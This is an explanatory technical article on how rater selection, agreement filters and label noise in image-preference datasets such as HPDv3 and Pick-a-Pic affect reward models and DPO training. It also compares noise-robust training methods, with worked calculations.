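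The paper doesn't give a formula for "80% convergence", so it's unclear how often the artists themselves would fail the test. If a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail 37% of the time. If instead two artists picked at random agreed on 80% of pairs, then about 89% of the artists chose the same image in a typical pair, and an artist would fail about 7% of the time.

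"Accuracy" in this test means agreement with the artists, so the score doesn't show whether a candidate missed pairs through carelessness or because they like a different style. The hiring process for HPDv2 was more accepting of unusual taste. According to *Human Preference Score v2*, candidates ranked 300 groups of images, and quality checkers compared the candidates' top choices with their own. A candidate who scored low could still be hired by explaining their decisions well, and 61% of all candidates were hired.

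The supplement to *HPSv3* describes the raters as 56% female and 89% aged 18 to 40, with students, freelancers, teachers and engineers among them. It argues that this group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". The labels therefore came from mostly young raters who could match reference answers supplied by artists.

### A guideline between rubric and taste

Under the guideline, raters should consider qualities including fine detail, text, artistry and aesthetics, then "choose the one you prefer". They should not judge only by how well the picture matches the prompt, or let image size affect the choice. The published guideline has no anchors, order of priority or rule for combining these qualities.

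HPDv3 is somewhere between a rubric and a survey of taste, because its guideline specifies what raters should look at but leaves them to decide which picture should win. In the earlier example of three red mugs, a rater could follow the guideline and choose either the dull picture with the right number of mugs or the lovely picture with a mug missing.

Ma and colleagues write that they imposed no fixed acceptance standard for HPDv3 because preference is subjective. They probably mean that raters had no official right answer for the pairs in the main dataset. A similar sentence in *Human Preference Score v2* refers to hiring raters, but that meaning hardly fits HPDv3, which had a fixed pass mark of 16 for raters.

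HPDv2's guideline also encourages personal preference, but it is closer to a rubric because it includes rules for when criteria conflict. A picture that is clearly more attractive and better formed wins even if the other matches the prompt better. If the two are about equally attractive, the one that matches the prompt better wins. In one worked example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns beats a blurry cat with severe structural faults. Under these rules, the picture with the missing mug would probably win.

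The HPDv3 raters also worked fast. On the two sample pairs in the supplement, they took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the quickest answers took about one second. An overall comparison in the study by Collins and colleagues took 53 seconds. Two pairs are too few to represent the whole project, but a rater who answers in one second is unlikely to have weighed five dimensions or even read a long prompt.

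### Three figures for agreement

Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 people judge each pair that went through their own annotation process. They report three percentages that are easy to confuse: a 90% agreement threshold, a 95% confidence cutoff for training data, and an average convergence of 76.5%.

A literal 90% threshold would be strict. With nine raters it requires a unanimous verdict, because eight out of nine is only 88.9%. With 19 raters it requires at least 18. Yet one of the supplement's sample pairs has eight raters out of nine on one side and a confidence of 0.98, so it passes the 95% cut while failing a literal 90% rule. (The supplement also describes the raters in both samples as trying to spot the synthetic image, which is a different question from which image they prefer.)

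The documentation that Ma and colleagues published with the data has a more extreme example, in which the raters split 12 to 7 and the confidence is 0.9999907. The example may be invented to show the file format, but according to the accompanying note, confidence reflects the raters' abilities and is independent of the vote split.

The formula isn't given, but a divided vote could produce such a high number. Suppose one image really is better and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time, or with odds of 4 to 1. The 12 votes outnumber the 7 by five, so the odds that the majority is right are $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. That is a confidence of 99.9%, even though more than a third of the raters chose the other image.

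The calculation assumes that the seven raters who chose the other picture made mistakes. If they simply liked it more, the vote accurately records divided opinion, and the 99.9% confidence applies only to which picture is more popular. A filter based on this kind of confidence can therefore keep many pairs that raters disagree about.

The 76.5% is an average over the dataset, and Ma and colleagues compare it with 59.9% for HPDv2. If every pair had reached 90% agreement, a simple average could not be 76.5%, so either the average includes pairs that missed the threshold or convergence is a different measure from agreement. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that two of its raters agreed 78.1% of the time, which is also hard to reconcile with 59.9%. Correcting 78.1% for chance gives 56%, which is close to 59.9%, so convergence may be some corrected measure.

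Even with a common definition of agreement, the comparison would depend on which images raters saw. HPDv2 had ten raters per image only in its test set, where agreement ranged from 61.6% when both generators were weak to 93.1% when Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with the much weaker GLIDE. HPDv3 includes real photographs and new generators alongside old ones, so more of its pairs may have had one clearly better image. Better raters may explain part of the rise from 59.9% to 76.5%, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

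*TIT-Score* (2025), which tests how well generators follow long prompts, has an agreement rule that others can check. Fifteen trained raters each choose an image or call a tie, and ten votes for the same option decide the result. If no option gets ten votes, an image wins if at least eight raters expressed a preference and at least 75% of those raters chose it. Experts decide the remaining cases and can declare a tie.

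Because the rule is explicit, developers know what the label means and can also see the rule's odd cases. If seven raters call a tie, six choose image 1 and two choose image 2, image 1 wins with 40% of the votes, although more raters saw no difference. A developer might accept that result or prefer to record a tie.

### What an agreement filter removes

Consider an invented rule that is simpler than HPDv3's: nine raters judge each pair separately, and the developer keeps it only if all nine agree. If a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular image, the chance of keeping the pair is

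$$P(\text{keep}) = p^9 + (1-p)^9$$

The table compares this rule with one rater's choice and with a majority vote. A "right" label names the image that most people prefer.

| How people split | One rater is right | Majority of nine is right | Pairs with nine unanimous | Unanimous label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 95% | over 99.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 98% | 13% | over 99.9% |
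| 60 to 40 | 60% | 73% | 1% | 97% |

The labels that survive are very clean, but they come mostly from pairs on which raters largely agree. If the developer starts with equal numbers of the three kinds of pair, the 95-to-5 pairs make up 81% of what is left and the 60-to-40 pairs about 1%. Getting one 60-to-40 pair through the filter takes around 97 such pairs, or about 870 ratings.

Training a strong generator often requires preference data on pairs of images close in quality. During reinforcement learning, the reward model compares several images from the same generator, which tend to be similar in quality. A reward model trained mostly on easy comparisons, such as sharp photographs against distorted faces, may have little basis for choosing between two good portraits.

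The filter also makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. For a given pair, unanimity raises the odds that the label names the popular image from $p/(1-p)$ to $(p/(1-p))^9$. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it becomes nine times as large:

$$9 \times \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For an 80-to-20 pair, the gap grows from 1.39 to 12.5. A reward model that fitted these labels exactly would give the more popular image over a 99.99% chance of winning, although one person in five prefers the other. Real networks learn from many similar pairs at once and won't fit each one exactly, but the filtered labels push them towards overconfidence. This miscalibration matters less if the developer only needs to know which image is more popular, because the order stays correct.

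The filter distorts minority tastes most. Suppose 30% of people like film grain and the rest dislike it, and two pictures differ only in grain. The filter would keep about 4% of such pairs, and the grainy picture would win only about one in 2,000 of those. Someone training a reward model on the result would conclude that almost nobody likes grain. If opinion were evenly divided, the filter would keep only 0.4% of the pairs, leaving almost no evidence about grain preferences.

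Majority voting has a milder form of the same effect. When preferences split 80 to 20, the majority label goes to the more popular image 98% of the time. Storing the vote counts avoids this, because developers can then treat a 12-to-7 vote as a 63% preference for the first image during training, and later users can still apply a filter. HPDv3's published files include the counts for pairs from its own raters, so other developers don't have to use the 95% cutoff.

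### Filters on images, prompts and labels

Later users of HPDv3 have applied more filters, mostly because of the age of its images. *Linear-DPO* (2026) kept only 210,008 comparisons between pictures from four newer generators and real images, on the grounds that older, weaker pictures could harm training of a strong generator. *Diff-Aid* (2026) kept only pairs with a confidence above 0.9 whose winner was a real image or came from FLUX or Kolors. That left 77,252 pairs, under 7% of the original dataset.

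The *Diff-Aid* rule depends on which picture won. If a FLUX picture beats one from Stable Diffusion 3, the pair can be kept, but if the FLUX picture loses, the pair is dropped. This makes sense for training a generator to imitate the best pictures available, but it would be a poor way to train a reward model. In the remaining pairs, FLUX pictures would lose only to each other, to Kolors pictures and to real images, so the model might learn to reward the look of FLUX.

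*HPSv3++* (2026) collected new labels to fill the gap in close comparisons. Its dataset, HPDv3++, pairs pictures that a single strong generator, Qwen-Image, made for the same prompt. Raters compared the pictures separately on how well they followed the prompt and on aesthetics, so a beautiful picture that left out a requested mug could lose on the first and win on the second.

Two AI judges then checked the human labels. The researchers discarded a label only if both judges disagreed with it, which they call a conservative rule. It removed about 50,000 of 145,000 text-following labels (34%) and 47,000 of 164,000 aesthetic labels (29%). If the judges had guessed independently at random, both would have disagreed with the human on 25% of pairs, so either many of the labels were wrong or the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

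One of the judges was HPSv3, which had learned to predict overall preference. It could easily favour a beautiful picture with two mugs over a dull one with the three that the prompt asked for. If the other judge miscounted, the rule would delete a correct human label. The test pairs went through the same check, so *HPSv3++* reports its 88.1% accuracy for text-following on a test that excludes pairs where both judges contradicted the human.

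Developers can also raise agreement by changing the prompts before anyone votes. For HPDv2, researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite users' image-generation prompts. About 15% of the originals named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and some made conflicting requests, such as a "renaissance oil painting" that was also "hyper-realist". ChatGPT reduced one long prompt of this kind to a plain request for a regal depiction of the goddess Isis. Raters can judge images against the simpler prompt more easily, but their choices no longer show whether a generator can produce the style the user wanted.

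Ban and colleagues also filtered the prompts they used for reinforcement learning, keeping only those that described a single picture in fluent English, with enough detail and without relying on obscure names. Training on 10,000 filtered prompts gave slightly better results than training on 100,000 unfiltered ones, according to an AI judge. The filter probably removed many nonsensical prompts, but it also removed requests from people who write in other languages or type only a few words, so the gain may not extend to them.

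### Votes from people who wrote the prompts

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected preferences through a web application where people entered their own prompts and compared the resulting pictures. It gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users. The second version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO*.

People who write their own prompts know what they meant, so they can see which picture is closer. A hired rater who reads "a cosy café" has to guess whether the writer wanted candles or bright windows. In Coyne's terms, the user supplies evidence that the developer lacks.

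Because only one person judged each pair, the researchers could not filter the data by agreement between raters. Instead, they banned users who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the application at once. This catches bots and careless clicking, but not mistakes by careful users, such as overlooking a sixth finger in an image.

Nobody controlled which prompts people wrote for Pick-a-Pic, either. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that 34.9% of the dataset's examples used prompts that appeared more than 50 times, and that these made up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. This small share of prompts therefore has a large influence on any reward model trained on the whole set.

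Pick-a-Pic records ties and an anonymous user identifier for each choice, both of which a majority label loses. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the identifiers to select the 631 users with the most pairs and model each one's preferences separately, holding back 50 pairs per user for testing. HPDv2 did not record who made each choice, so nobody can tell whether its unusual votes came from a few people with consistent tastes or from many people making mistakes.

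HPDv3 also contains votes of this kind. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers users four pictures for each prompt. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 images and the users' selections from the chat platform Discord. Choosing one picture from four yields up to three pairs but doesn't rank the rejected three. Users may also pick the image that suits their project, even if another has fewer faults.

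The Midjourney pairs and the pairs carried over from HPDv2 have no vote counts or confidence scores. The general description of HPDv3, that 9 to 19 specialists validated every choice, therefore applies to only part of the dataset.

### Does HPDv3 train a better reward model?

Ma and colleagues tested the data by training the same kind of reward model on different datasets and measuring the percentage of human choices it predicted correctly on each test set.

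| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPSv3's training data | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

HPSv3 was also trained on all three rival datasets, so the last row is not a clear win for HPDv3. Of its roughly 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 (43%) came from the new annotation process and passed its 95% agreement cutoff. The rest came from Pick-a-Pic (350,000), HPDv2 (250,000), Midjourney (150,000) and ImageReward (120,000).

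Among the other three datasets, each gives the best result on its own test set. A mixture that contains some of each should do well on all three tests, and this one also has more pairs than any of the three datasets. It beats the best of them by 1.3 points on the ImageReward test, 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic and 3.1 on HPDv2. Its lead on the HPDv3 test is much larger, at 10.3 points, but it has an advantage there because it is the only training set with pairs from the same annotation process as the test.

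The network matters too. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, reached only 63.5% on the HPDv3 test when trained under the same conditions as HPSv3. HPSv3's newer network scored higher than that even when trained only on HPDv2's data.

The paper's results support using a large and varied mixture, but they don't show that strict agreement made the labels more useful. To find out, a researcher would have to train the same network twice on equal numbers of pairs from the same pool, once with the agreement filter and once without, and test both versions on unfiltered pairs. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

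An accuracy of 76.9% is not the most that disagreement among raters allows, even though it happens to be close to the 76.5% convergence. *HPSv3++* has since reached 86.7% on the same test. Most of the gain came from a training stage that added unlabelled pictures and accounted for how capable the generator was. After the stage that introduced the new human labels, accuracy on this test was still only 76.5%.

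### Filtering people instead of pairs

A developer can also discard raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied how this affects text ratings. They looked for raters who contradicted themselves, whereas tests like HPDv3's measure disagreement with other raters. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, then gave 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Another rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

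In a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people, the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people made the dataset stricter about harm and changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared opinion, removing it should not move the average in one direction.

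The stricter labels aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so the scale may make severe raters look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. Still, the 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters can change the labels a great deal, though the effect could be larger or smaller for images.

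Removing raters can have the opposite effect to removing contested pairs. Suppose six of ten raters dislike film grain and four like it, and all ten are careful. Dropping contested pairs removes most comparisons decided by grain, so the reward model learns little about it. If the rule instead drops the raters who disagree most with the majority, it removes the four who like grain. The remaining six reject grain unanimously, so their votes pass any agreement filter, and the reward model learns that grain is a fault even though 40% of the original raters liked it.

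When a developer uses both rules, their order can therefore affect the measured agreement. HPDv3 tested raters against the artists' choices before it measured agreement among them, so some of that agreement may come from turning away people with different tastes.

Comparing each rater's answers with their own earlier answers avoids this problem, because someone who chooses the grainy picture every time is consistent. But it won't catch a rater who ignores the prompt every time. To catch that rater, the developer can use gold items with factual answers, such as the number of mugs in a picture, and leave questions of style out of the entry test.

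## What inconsistent labels do to the trained model

A preference label is wrong when the image marked as better is the worse one by the intended standard. The flip rate is the share of labels in a dataset that are wrong. A label can be wrong because the rater was tired, the rubric was unclear or the rater used a different standard, and the stored pair doesn't show which. The harm to the trained model depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern.

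### Random flips shrink the signal

Suppose that raters who applied the standard correctly would choose image 1 with probability $p$, and that each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the images look like. The label names image 1 if image 1 won and the label survived, or if image 1 lost and the label flipped:

$$P(\text{label names image 1}) = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

Subtracting one-half from both sides shows that a true lead of $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ appears in the labels as $(1-2e)(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. With a flip rate of 20%, a 73% preference appears as 64%.

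A reward model fitted to these labels learns reward gaps that are too small. At the same 20% flip rate, it learns a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 as 0.57 and a gap of 3 as 1.22. The learned gap can't exceed 1.39, because even when every rater would choose the same image, a fifth of the labels name the other one. With unlimited data, the reward model would still learn which image is better as long as the flip rate is below 50%.

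With limited data, a smaller lead is harder to tell from luck. When opinion is fairly even, the typical random error in a vote share based on $n$ labels is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The ratio of the lead to this error is therefore

$$2(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{n}$$

To keep the ratio constant as the flip rate rises, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$.

| Flip rate | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed for the same signal |
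|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | 0% | no number is enough |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. To guarantee the same model quality as clean labels, it needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs. The proof covers a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, and it requires training pairs that cover the relevant features well, so the factor is only a guide for a full image generator.

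Flipped labels in a test set have a similar effect. If one reward model picks the right image 80% of the time and another 90%, they would score 68% and 74% on a test set with 20% of its labels flipped. The better model's lead would shrink from ten points to six.

### From agreement to a flip rate

A developer without reference answers can't observe the flip rate, but can estimate it from agreement under some strong assumptions. Let each rater match the standard with probability $a$, so that $e = 1 - a$, and let their errors be independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

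$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2 \qquad \text{so} \qquad (2a-1)^2 = 2A - 1$$

Since $2a - 1$ equals $1 - 2e$, the number of labels needed is proportional to $1/(2A-1)$. If the better image is equally likely to be on either side, $2A - 1$ equals Cohen's kappa, because chance agreement is 50%. Halving kappa therefore doubles the number of labels a developer needs.

The table applies this conversion to the agreement figures already given for three datasets. It treats the average convergence that *HPSv3* reports as agreement between two raters.

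| Dataset | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one rater | Labels needed, compared with perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3, convergence | 76.5% | 86% | 1.9 times as many |
| ImageReward | 65.3% | 78% | 3.3 times |
| HPDv2, convergence | 59.9% | 72% | 5.1 times |
| HPDv2, researchers' own figure | 78.1% | 87% | 1.8 times |

Based on the convergence figures, a developer would need about 2.7 times as many single-rater labels from HPDv2's raters as from HPDv3's. But HPDv3's advantage disappears if the right figure for HPDv2 is 78.1%, which it may be, since the meaning of "convergence" is unclear. The accuracies are also for a single rater's vote. HPDv3 combined 9 to 19 votes on each pair that its own raters judged, so fewer than 14% of those stored labels should be wrong.

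The conversion also assumes that every pair has a right answer and that raters are equally accurate on every pair. Suppose raters are always right on half the pairs and guess at random on the rest. They agree on 75% of pairs, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 85%, but they are right only 75% of the time. When difficulty varies like this, the formula gives an upper limit on average accuracy.

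### Flipping labels on purpose

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much swapped preference labels harm image generators. They swapped the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20% or 30% of pairs in Pick-a-Pic's second version, then used Diffusion-DPO to train two open generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and SDXL, on the altered data. This table gives the average ImageReward scores of the resulting pictures and the share of DPO's improvement that remained.

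| Labels flipped | Lead remaining in theory | SD1.5 score | Improvement kept | SDXL score | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | −0.15 | – | 0.51 | – |
| 0% | 100% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.79 | 78% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.70 | 53% |
| 30% | 40% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.66 | 42% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels removed about half the benefit of training. The SDXL results follow the $1-2e$ rule quite closely, and the SD1.5 results are somewhat worse than it predicts. Some of the match may be luck, since an ImageReward score need not rise in proportion to the signal in the labels. Training still helped SD1.5 when 30% of the labels were flipped. Zhang and colleagues stress that its score turned negative at that level, but it was even lower before DPO.

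Pick-a-Pic presumably had some wrong labels before anyone flipped any. The comparison is still valid, because the original errors and the added flips each shrink the lead by a factor, and these factors multiply. If 10% of labels are already wrong and a researcher flips a random 20% of all labels, 26% end up wrong, and the remaining lead is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the true one.

The size of the dataset makes the loss more surprising. By the $1/(1-2e)^2$ rule, 959,000 pairs with 20% flipped carry as much information as about 345,000 clean ones, which still seems like plenty. A likely explanation is that each flipped pair cancels the push from a correct one, so the generator moves less far in a training run of fixed length, however many pairs are available.

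Both generators are old, from 2022 and 2023, and programs did all the scoring. On SD1.5, three other scorers also showed only 29% to 33% of the improvement remaining when 30% of the labels were flipped. One of them, PickScore, was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic. On SDXL, PickScore and an aesthetic score hardly changed when 10% were flipped. Zhang and colleagues add that random flips differ from real minority choices, which may depend on how hard a pair is to judge or how good its images are.

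Language models trained with DPO show a similar weakness. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers, by 8.7%. Three modified versions of DPO lost between 2.9% and 5.4%.

Errors do less damage when they change from one round of training to the next. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on comparisons between its pictures. Training remained robust when a random 10% of the comparisons gave the wrong winner. Each round has new pictures and new random errors, so the generator has no fixed set of wrong labels to memorise. *Pref-GRPO* describes 10% as close to typical human disagreement on images, but two raters with that error rate would agree 82% of the time, far more often than ImageReward's raters did.

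### When raters make the same mistake

Wrong labels in real datasets are rarely spread evenly. One prompt in Pick-a-Pic describes a human girl who used to be a cat. When Zhang and colleagues showed the prompt's two images to 25 people, 18 preferred the one labeled as worse. The other seven agreed with the label, so it may reflect a minority taste rather than a mistake. If the same taste affects the labels of many pairs, its effects on the trained model add up.

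In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, 250 compare a warmly lit picture with a deformed hand to a plain picture with normal hands, and the standard favours the plain one. Each rater has an 80% chance of choosing the warmly lit picture, and the labels on the other 750 pairs are all correct. The overall flip rate is 20%, the same as in the random case, but among those 250 pairs it is 80%, so $1-2e$ is −0.6 and the signal about hands is reversed.

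More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000, the reward model would be trained on about 2,000 wrong labels about hands instead of 200, and would learn more strongly that warm light makes up for a bad hand. Adding raters doesn't help either, because a majority of five would choose the wrong picture in 94% of these pairs, compared with 80% for a single rater.

The overall agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because two raters would agree on 68% of the difficult pairs and on all the others, or 92% overall. The conversion formula would give a flip rate of 4%, one-fifth of the true rate on the difficult pairs. A gold set with reference answers about hands would quickly expose the error.

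Patterned errors can be less harmful than random ones. In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained SD1.5 on 1,250 pairs with human labels and 3,750 with labels from an AI model, which agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time. For comparison, they replaced the AI's labels with human ones and randomly flipped 20% of those. Ordinary DPO reached a PickScore of 21.71 with the AI's labels and 21.49 with the random flips. The AI may have made most of its mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, while random flips also reverse labels on pairs with a clear winner.

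### Repeated and soft labels

The simplest remedy is to ask several people to rate each pair and take the majority's choice. If each rater is right 80% of the time and errs independently, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. But collecting one vote on each of three different pairs gives about 1.7 times as much signal as combining three votes on one pair, by the same $(1-2e)^2$ rule. Repeated votes are therefore most useful when good pairs are scarce or when the developer needs to measure agreement.

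Zhang and colleagues relabelled each image pair by majority vote, combining the original human label with the choices of four automatic scorers. Ordinary DPO on the new labels raised SD1.5's ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32. However, they used the same four scorers to grade the results, so the improvement partly reflects training the model to match the scorers that tested it.

Soft labels keep the original choice but tell the model not to trust it fully. If $\ell(\text{label})$ is the usual penalty and $\ell(\text{reversed})$ is the penalty for the opposite choice, the loss becomes

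$$\ell_{\text{soft}} = (1-e)\,\ell(\text{label}) + e\,\ell(\text{reversed})$$

With $e$ at 10%, the penalty for a pair is lowest when the model gives the chosen image a 90% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. A larger gap increases the penalty, which limits how far training shifts the model to fit a mistaken label.

The developer has to choose $e$, and soft labels also weaken correct votes. Random flips at 20% already reduce a 73% preference to 64%, and softening those labels by another 20% reduces it to 58%. If a dataset stores vote counts, the developer can train on them instead of guessing $e$.

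### Subtracting the expected damage

Robust DPO, the method in *Provably Robust DPO*, changes a sign in the soft-label formula and rescales the result:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{label}) - e\,\ell(\text{reversed})}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the better image's reward is 1 higher than the other's, so the usual penalty is 0.31 for the correct label and 1.31 for the wrong one. With a flip rate of 20%, the robust penalty is −0.02 when the label is correct and 1.65 when it has flipped. The average over four correct labels and one flipped label is 0.31, the same as the usual penalty for a correct label. This correction works for any reward gap, so on average the model trains as if no labels had been flipped.

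Robust DPO makes training steps larger. At this gap, ordinary DPO pushes the two images apart with a strength of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for soft labels and 0.60 for robust DPO. Robust DPO also pushes harder in the wrong direction when a label has flipped, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones. As the flip rate nears 50%, the denominator in robust DPO approaches zero and the penalties become very large.

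The method assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong and that the developer knows this chance. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, in which the developer tries several values and checks each on data kept out of training. The developer could also estimate a starting value from how often raters agree, if the assumptions used to convert agreement into an error rate hold.

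Chowdhury and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, soft labels and robust DPO on a language model that completed film reviews. The true reward was another program's rating of how positive each review was. With 40% of 10,000 training labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, soft labels 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, soft labels did help, scoring 0.87 against 0.78 for the ordinary loss and 0.94 for the robust one. The task was easy because the model had to learn only one quality and the researchers had removed close pairs, so 10,000 labels were more useful than they would be on a harder task.

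The benefit for images was much smaller. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels randomly flipped, Zhang and colleagues found ImageReward scores of 0.11, 0.03 and −0.02 for robust DPO on SD1.5, against 0.05, 0.00 and −0.05 for ordinary DPO. Robust DPO is designed for this kind of random error. With no added flips, robust DPO scored 0.20 and ordinary DPO scored 0.16. Zhang and colleagues say that robust DPO brings no improvement on real image data, although their results show a small one on most measures.

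### Finding the doubtful labels during training

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive-DPO, gives each pair a separate weight. It relies on an observation from earlier research that networks tend to learn the common pattern in their data before they memorise exceptions. If a label keeps conflicting with what a partly trained generator has learned, the label may be an exception.

The method compares the current generator with smoothed averages of its earlier versions. For each pair, every version $m$ gives an implied lead $\ell_m$ to the image that the label names as the winner. The method then calculates two quantities:

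$$c = 1 - \text{mean of } \sigma(\rho\,\ell_m) \qquad\qquad s = \text{variance of } \ell_m$$

$c$ is high when the versions contradict the label, and $s$ is high when the size of the lead varies between versions. The constant $\rho$ sets the scale. The paper calls $c$ and $s$ "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses information about annotators, and Pick-a-Pic has only one vote per pair.

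Their product, $u = s \times c$, is the pair's doubt score. It sets the pair's weight $W$ and a margin $\Gamma$ in the DPO loss:

$$W = \frac{1}{1+k_1 u} \qquad \Gamma = k_2u^2 + c_2 \qquad \text{loss} = -W \ln \sigma(\beta\ell - \Gamma)$$

With $k_1 = 10$, the value used for SD1.5, a pair with no doubt ($u = 0$) keeps its full weight and one with $u = 0.1$ keeps half. Because $k_2$ is negative, trusted pairs get a larger margin, so the generator has to separate their images more clearly.

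In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the share of flipped pairs rose with $u$, as it should. But because the two quantities are multiplied, a pair keeps its full weight when $s$ is zero. This happens when all the versions reject a label by the same amount, which might be how a plain mistake looks.

Adaptive-DPO raised SD1.5's ImageReward score to 0.43 on the original labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the score was 0.31, about twice what ordinary DPO achieved on the original labels. The improvement on SDXL was smaller, from 0.87 to 0.95. Most of the benefit came from the weights, since SD1.5 still scored 0.41 without the adaptive margin. The exact formula for the weights mattered a lot, since one alternative gave a score of only 0.07. Training took 32 hours instead of 25.

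One comparison casts some doubt on the scores. Zhang and colleagues also trained SD1.5 simply to imitate the winning images. This version scored 0.31, well above ordinary DPO, yet they describe its pictures as low in quality. A test with human viewers would better show how much Adaptive-DPO improved the pictures.

When a dataset identifies its raters, a training method can estimate how reliable each rater is, rather than how reliable the label on each pair is. *RE-PO* (2025) did this with MultiPref, a collection of text comparisons by 227 raters, and updated the estimates during training. With the adjustment, an 8-billion-parameter language model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 39.3% to 44.4%. This is better evidence than a test with artificially flipped labels, because the raters really disagreed. However, a single reliability figure can't describe a rater who is careful about lettering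 but careless about hands. A careful rater with unusual taste may also get a low figure.

### Predicting an uncertain reward

The HPSv3 reward model deals with unreliable labels by predicting a range of possible rewards for each picture. Its network outputs an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for a bell curve, and the chance that image 1 wins is the usual Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both curves:

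$$P(\text{image 1 wins}) = \iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\,N(r_1;\mu_1,s_1)\,N(r_2;\mu_2,s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

If the averages differ by 3 and both spreads are zero, image 1 has a 95% chance of winning. If both spreads are 2, its chance falls to about 81%. If a rater then picks image 2, the penalty is about 1.7 instead of 3.0, so the network doesn't have to change its rewards as much to fit the surprising vote.

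For this to work, the network must estimate from a picture and its prompt how uncertain the reward is. It can't detect that a particular rater was tired, and a wide spread doesn't show whether people made mistakes or had different tastes.

*HPSv3* compares the new loss with the ordinary one on the same network. The new loss raised the model's accuracy in predicting human choices from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, and by between 0.1 and 0.7 points on three other test sets. A larger network had a much bigger effect, raising accuracy on HPDv3 from 66.3% to 76.9%.

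### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

Patterned errors call for a different remedy, because no single flip rate describes them. DeDPO, the method of Pham and colleagues, has an AI model label every pair and people label a random sample of them. The loss has two parts:

$$L = \underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{mean}}\;\ell(\text{AI label}) \;+\; \underset{\text{human-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}}\big[\ell(\text{human label}) - \ell(\text{AI label})\big]$$

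The second part estimates how much the AI's mistakes distort the first part and adds the difference back. When people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, each human correction counts four times. If the AI rejects image 1 (a label of 0) and the person prefers it (a label of 1), the training target becomes 4 instead of 1. The correction also represents three pairs that nobody checked, where the AI probably made similar mistakes.

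On average, DeDPO gives the same loss as human labels on every pair would, however inaccurate the AI's labels are. This holds only if the human sample is representative and the AI did not learn from those same labels. The method also treats the human labels as correct. If the raters share a preference for warm light, DeDPO will extend it to the whole dataset and multiply their mistakes by four. A developer who uses it therefore has good reason to spend most of the calibration budget on the small human-labeled sample.

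Pham and colleagues tested it on 5,000 pairs from a filtered selection of human preference data. These are the PickScores:

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels, ordinary DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same mixture, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels, ordinary DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |

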